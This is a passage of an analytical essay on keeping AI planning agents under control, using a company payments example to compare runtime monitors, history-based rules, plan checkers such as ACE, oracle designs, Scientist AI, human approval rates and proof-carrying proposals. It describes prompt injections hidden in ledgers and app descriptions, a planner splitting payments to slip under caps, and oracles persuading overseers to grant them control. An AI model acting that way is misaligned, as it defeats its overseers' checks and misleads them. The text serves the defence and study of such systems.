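A monitor that can hold actions back can also enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a policy might require every batch of payments to end with an audit record. Partway through a batch, the policy is not yet satisfied, but adding the record would satisfy it. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to refuse the first payment, while one that can hold payments back waits for the audit record and then releases everything.

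Ligatti and colleagues use the term "renewal properties" for the policies that this method can enforce. A run that never ends is acceptable under such a policy exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points along the way. Every safety property is a renewal property, but a guarantee that the company eventually pays every invoice is not. If a new invoice always arrives before the company has paid the last one, the company can pay every invoice eventually and still always have one outstanding.

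The method fails when the planner needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot get a reply to a message without actually sending it. If the paper merchant ships goods only after receiving a deposit, the monitor has to release the deposit before the planner proposes its next step. Delay can also change an action's effect, for example when a payment arrives too late for a discount.

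### Rules that depend on what a party has read

A monitor can keep a record of what someone has read as well as what they have spent. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule for analysts who advise companies and must not use one client's secrets to help a competitor. The rule puts competing companies in the same group. An analyst may start with any company in a group, but after reading its files may not read those of any other company in that group. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files can still read a bank's, but not Oil Company B's. The computer keeps a table of who has read what and checks it at each request.

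This rule alone still lets information pass indirectly. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and the bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone who can read one company's confidential files from writing to another company's files. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that this is severe, because a person can get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version relaxes the rule and adds walls when people write.

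For the company, the Chinese Wall amounts to a stricter substitute for controlling information flow. Basin (2012) lists history-based access rules among the policies a monitor can enforce by stopping a program. Under the Chinese Wall, if three of the eight suppliers compete, a planner that has read the prices of one cannot read those of the other two. Brewer and Nash prove that reading every company's data takes at least as many people as there are companies in the largest group of competitors, so the company would need at least three planners.

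If a planner keeps its memory when it is restarted under a new name, its history must carry over too. Brewer and Nash make a similar point about people. If the computer kept a separate history for each program an analyst used, the analyst could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs.

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposes a broader version for AI agents. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* (2026) describes a "Trust Ratchet", which removes capabilities from an agent when certain events occur and never restores them during the same task. The evidence for this vendor's design is a worked example, with no test results.

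In the example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the system closes the agent's routes to the processor and the support desk before letting the agent see the report. The agent can then only read the two ledgers and post the summary. One ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it but no longer has that capability. The summary has a fixed format with no free text, so it has little room for the account history either.

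Silverlock acknowledges that its design cannot prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker controls, an output format that allows too much, or a route that the system does not check. The design also starts each task with a fresh set of capabilities. This is convenient for honest work, but if a spending limit also reset with each task, the planner could pay 1,000 in each of five tasks. To prevent this, the company would have to store the running total outside the task.

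### Separation of duty

A company can divide a transaction among several people instead of giving the monitor a longer memory, so that no one person can complete the transaction. David Clark and David Wilson made this division central to their 1987 model of commercial security, which aims to keep company records accurate. It lets employees change important records only through approved programs. Brewer and Nash describe one of its rules, which requires the system to list which user may run which program on which records.

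In the payments example, one clerk might record deliveries and another might approve payments, while the planner could do neither. The monitor would accept a payment only if it did not exceed the unpaid value of a recorded delivery, and would then subtract the payment from that value. Five payments of 1,000 would go through only if the records showed deliveries worth at least 5,000. The monitor would also block payment of the invoice for paper that never arrived, which a running total cannot detect. But a clerk who colluded with the merchant could still record a false delivery.

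Splitting the planner from the executor does not provide this protection by itself, because the executor makes no judgements. A second person also adds little protection if they see only one payment at a time. Someone asked to approve one payment of 1,000 to a familiar supplier has no more evidence than the monitor has that four more are coming.

Fixed job assignments can be awkward in a small office. A more flexible rule lets the same clerk prepare some payments and approve others, but never prepare and approve the same payment. The system then has to record who did what, so separation of duty becomes a history-dependent rule as well. Nash and Poland describe a product, widely used for financial transactions, that includes separation of duty but does not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. A company can therefore get much of the benefit without adopting Clark and Wilson's whole model.

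### Checking the whole plan

If the planner has to submit a complete plan, a checker can reject all five payments together. Schneider's limits do not apply to such a checker, because they concern monitors that observe only the steps so far. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can address information flow because it can compare possible runs.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) applies static analysis to AI agents that use apps from many developers. It responds to attacks on an earlier system, whose planner read the apps' own descriptions. In one attack, the description of a malicious fare-calculating app included an instruction to the planner to leave out a rival app.

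ACE prevents this by planning in two stages. A language model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, without knowing which apps are on the system. For a request to email a file, it might invent a "file reader" and an "email sender" and write a short program that uses them. Any branches and loops in the program must be simple enough for a checker to analyse. Another model then produces the concrete plan by matching each invented app to a real one. It considers each possible match separately, so one app's description cannot affect how it judges another app.

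Before the concrete plan runs, a checker follows the labels on its data, as SPA's does. Each app is cleared for certain labels, such as "financial", and the checker rejects the plan if an app could receive data it isn't cleared for. For example, it rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. If the plan passes, each app runs in isolation with only the access it needs.

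In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) give an example of a loop that is dangerous only because it repeats. The loop sends the contents of a variable over the network and then loads bank details into the same variable. The first message is harmless because the variable is empty, but the second contains the bank details. Before the program sends anything, the checker finds the leak by working through the loop until the labels stop changing.

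ACE did well in tests against hidden instructions. In all 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, it never ran the attacker's app. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these as security failures, because the hidden instructions had no influence and the app suited the user's request. However, both benchmarks measure only which apps run, so they would not detect a permitted app that paid too much.

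The effect on usefulness varied with the language model. On InjecAgent, ACE used the expected app in about 84 per cent of cases with GPT-4o, but only about 60 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. On tasks that required several steps, it reached the right final result 80 to 100 per cent of the time with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Some tasks failed because the planner did not know which apps were available. When asked to "find my future flight", it invented an app for finding flights. The real app searched existing reservations, so the matching model rejected it and the task failed. These models are all old now, and a current one might fail fewer tasks.

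Like CaMeL and FIDES, ACE relies on an honest planner and treats the abstract planner as its most trusted component. A planner with its own aims could write a loop that pays the paper merchant 1,000 five times. ACE's checker would accept the plan if the labels allowed its data flows, because the checker tracks where data goes but does not total the payments. ACE also depends on the user to label every information source, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it will not detect leaks of data the user mislabelled.

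A company could extend the checker to calculate the largest total each plan might pay. This is easy for a loop that runs exactly five times. If the number of payments depends on an invoice that the program reads later, the checker has to assume the highest possible total or leave the decision to a monitor that counts payments as they happen. The checker and the monitor work well together, and Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce more than static analysis can.

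Even a perfect check of each plan covers only that plan. ACE handles one request at a time and leaves longer exchanges to future work. Five requests on five days could produce five plans that each include one payment of 1,000, and every plan would pass. The checker would need the monitor's running total, as well as the plan, to catch the combined payments.

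## The overseer's judgement as part of the mechanism

Most limits on a planner eventually refer a decision to a person. The head of accounts set the cap of 1,000 so that someone would review any larger payment. When the paper merchant sends an invoice for 5,000, the planner writes a proposal with a short explanation, and the head of accounts reads it and approves. The monitor confirms the approval and the executor pays. Every check has worked, but none examined the explanation or its effect on the head of accounts.

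A proposal can have an effect even if the overseer refuses it. For example, the planner might mention in its explanation of a payment that another supplier often delivers late. If the head of accounts rejects the payment but later orders less from that supplier because of the remark, the planner has changed how the company spends its money without the executor doing anything.

The first premise of the safety argument therefore leaves out the effects the planner causes through people who read its text (*E*<sub>r</sub>). Researchers debated *E*<sub>r</sub> long before companies used AI agents, because they wanted to know whether a very capable AI would be safe if it could only answer questions.

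### Oracles and tools

An AI that acts on the world only by answering questions is called an oracle. A planner that only makes proposals is an oracle whose answers are proposals. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explained that even a perfectly confined oracle can be dangerous because its answers affect the world. A sufficiently skilled oracle that seeks more control might persuade the people in charge to grant it.

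Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this worry came from imagining the AI as a prisoner. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed "tool" AI instead. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to bring anything about, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, though the tool might misunderstand a question. He also pointed out that nearly all existing software either worked this way or could easily be set up to.

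In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that the difficulty was hidden in the second step. A program that explains a complicated plan has to choose among many possible explanations, so it needs a way to score them. A natural score, according to Yudkowsky, is how closely the reader's beliefs will match reality afterwards. To use this score, the program has to predict how each explanation will affect the reader and choose on that basis. If the score instead measures how good the final outcome is, a false explanation can beat a true one. Nobody has to give the program a motive to deceive, because it is already designed to choose text by its effects.

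Yudkowsky also doubted that readers could check the answers. If a chess program recommends a move, the full reason is a search through billions of positions. If an oracle claims that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as described, so they can approve the plan only by trusting the oracle. Yudkowsky tried to work out exactly what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, but admitted making little progress.

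Karnofsky's argument works well for a route planner, since anyone can read a route and a bad one soon becomes obvious on the road. It is weaker for the language models that now serve as planners. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals in the relevant sense. But developers usually then train it with human ratings of its answers, which rewards text for its effect on a reader. This training removes Karnofsky's reason for assuming that a planner won't mislead its overseer, though it doesn't establish that the planner will.

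### Answers chosen as if nobody would read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke accepted the pessimistic view of oracles and looked for rewards that would make manipulation pointless. They assumed that the oracle maximises its reward and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle.

Their first design is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. The oracle therefore gains nothing from any effect its answer has on readers.

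Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *H* the event that the answer stays hidden. The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>H</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>H</sub> is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. One suitable score is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>. Its average when *H* happens is the negative of the variance of *F* minus (*E*[*F* | *H*] − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *E*[*F* | *H*] is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle controls only the last term, so its best answer is *o* = *E*[*F* | *H*].

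Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the company earned its basic profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. With a basic profit of 6 and a prediction of 6, for example, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but stayed wrong when investors saw them, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions. An oracle rewarded for being right after people had read its answer would instead learn to predict 10.5 for this company, which would be accurate only because the oracle had predicted it (4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

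The design suits forecasts better than proposals. A company could ask how much paper it will use next month, hide the answer and compare it with what happens. The company can't score a hidden proposal to change suppliers unless it changes suppliers anyway. The automatic scoring must also be impossible to manipulate. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first may then base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's.

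The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A planner that picks one of eight payment handles is similar. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it might give a series of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. The same risk arises if two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer before anyone has checked the first half. People do read these answers, so a prediction can still make itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it.

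Both designs protect the reader only if the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers specified. Soares's objection was about planners that may not.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI designed to have no preference about what its readers do. It has a world model, which generates explanations of the available data, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so a fully trained system couldn't choose an answer based on the effects it would have. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, much as the counterfactual oracle does.

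Its training data separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The system records that the company said so, and treats whether it is true as a separate question. In the payments example, the system would treat "the merchant says the paper arrived" as a fact and assign a probability to "the paper arrived".

Bengio and colleagues point out that a system of this kind could become harmful if someone turned it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The guardrail would do part of the overseer's job. They say it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which conflicts with Anderson's requirement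 that a monitor be small.

The follow-up applies the guardrail to the predictor's own answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the system compare the odds of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The system withholds the answer if

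ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where ln is the natural logarithm and α is a threshold that people set. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the difference is about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Unlike an ordinary monitor, this rule deals directly with *E*<sub>r</sub>, because it asks what will happen once somebody reads the answer.

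A dishonest predictor could defeat the rule by underestimating harm. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, measured among the random predictors from which training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated underestimates. They expect *C* to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

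Nobody has measured either number, so the theorem only states what would have to be true for the design to be safe. It also doesn't cover prompt injection, agents that people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes such as an isolated error about whether to pay the merchant 5,000. People also have to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think an imperfect one is enough for their purpose.

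### How carefully people approve

For now, people usually read the proposals, and the best evidence about such readers comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The constant requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

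Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if only one request in a hundred were bad. It is more telling that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned the permission checks off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

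Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. An automated classifier judged the same commands. The table is calculated from the totals that Anthropic reports.

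| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, because the testers caught just 5.2 per cent of the commands the classifier missed. They caught 14.6 per cent of those it blocked.

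Testers also became less attentive with use, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An overseer who approves every small payment may therefore be less likely to notice an important one.

These numbers probably understate how carefully people protect their own property, because the testers had no real project to lose. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier would block safe ones. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that a company should not count on a routine click as a safeguard without testing its own staff. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

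People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, and the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users approved. But it suggests that the head of accounts would do better to review one payment plan a week than to approve 40 payments as they arrive.

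Many organisations are dropping human approval. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70 per cent said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Yudkowsky predicted something like this in 2012, arguing that most software doesn't consult people because their advice costs too much or adds too little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for an agent's user, from operator to observer. Approver is the fourth, so an organisation that gives up approval has only the observer role left.

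### Arguments that change the reader's mind

The experiment with planted commands measured inattention, since no argument accompanied the request. Evidence on persuasion comes mainly from other settings. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without that information, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

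A debate between strangers is different from an accountant reading a proposal, and an accountant can look up the invoice. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the result gives some reason to think that attention is not enough to protect an overseer from being persuaded, because people in a debate are paying attention. A planner that has worked with one overseer for months would also have far more information about that person than GPT-4 had about the people it debated.

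More training for reviewers might help with fatigue, but the planner would still influence what they believe. The alternative is to stop making acceptance of a proposal depend on the planner's explanation.

### Proposals that come with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) shows how a computer can safely accept a program from someone it doesn't trust. An early use was for small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine. The method has four steps:

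1. The computer's owner publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The owner's software examines the program and works out the exact statement that must be true for it to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid and that the proof establishes that statement. If so, the program may run.

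The producer does the hard part, which is finding the proof, and the checker only verifies it. The owner doesn't need to know whether the producer is honest. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

Using a proof checker on an AI planner's proposals largely removes the reader from the decision to accept them. The planner may be far more capable than the checker, but persuasion has no effect on a program that only tests whether one line follows from another. Scientist AI's guardrail has to match the ability of the AI it guards, whereas a proof checker can stay small enough to verify.

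A checker can also accept work that is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the language that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues used for their monitor. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 197 days. Lean's community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), and nobody had to find Claude's reasoning convincing.

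People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. That was manageable because the hypothesis is short, and mathematicians had agreed on what it says for more than a century before the proof existed. A planner's overseer rarely has such a short and well-established statement to check against.

### A matching invoice and a wise purchase

Some claims about a payment are precise enough for a checker. Suppose the merchant's invoice for 740 is for 37 boxes of paper at 20 each. The planner proposes payment and attaches the numbers of the order and the delivery record. The checker then confirms from the company's own records that:

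- the order names the same supplier as the payment;
- the agreed price was 20 a box;
- at least 37 of the boxes delivered under that order are still unpaid;
- 37 × 20 = 740.

Finding the right records may take skill, since one invoice can cover parts of several orders, but checking them takes simple arithmetic and doesn't rely on the planner's explanation. The same checker can handle the invoice for 5,000, so the head of accounts no longer has to read a justification for each large payment of this kind.

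Even this claim depends on decisions that have to be made outside the proof. If the merchant's name for the paper differs from the one on the order, somebody has to record that both names mean the same product. The checker also relies on records, so a false delivery record will lead it to a false conclusion.

"This purchase is wise" is a different sort of claim, because it depends on how much paper the company will need, what else it could do with the money and how far it trusts the merchant. The company could turn parts of this judgement into rules, such as a ban on buying paper that a listed supplier offers for less. But somebody still has to decide whether the cheapest paper is good enough, and whether saving money matters more than keeping a reliable supplier. Most of what people want from a capable planner is advice on questions like these.

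A precise rule may also be the wrong one. Karnofsky quotes Wei Dai's worry that someone will prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof used a mistaken definition of safety. Dai noted that comparable mistakes still happened in cryptography after decades of work on such proofs. If the planner drafts the rule, it again influences whoever reads the draft, and the effect lasts longer because the checker will apply that rule to every later payment.

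The company can still use the checker to handle the hundreds of payments that only have to match an order, so that the head of accounts can concentrate on a few decisions about what to buy and from whom. The planner may advise on those decisions too, but the head of accounts should be able to get the important facts elsewhere, for instance by asking the staff who use the paper.
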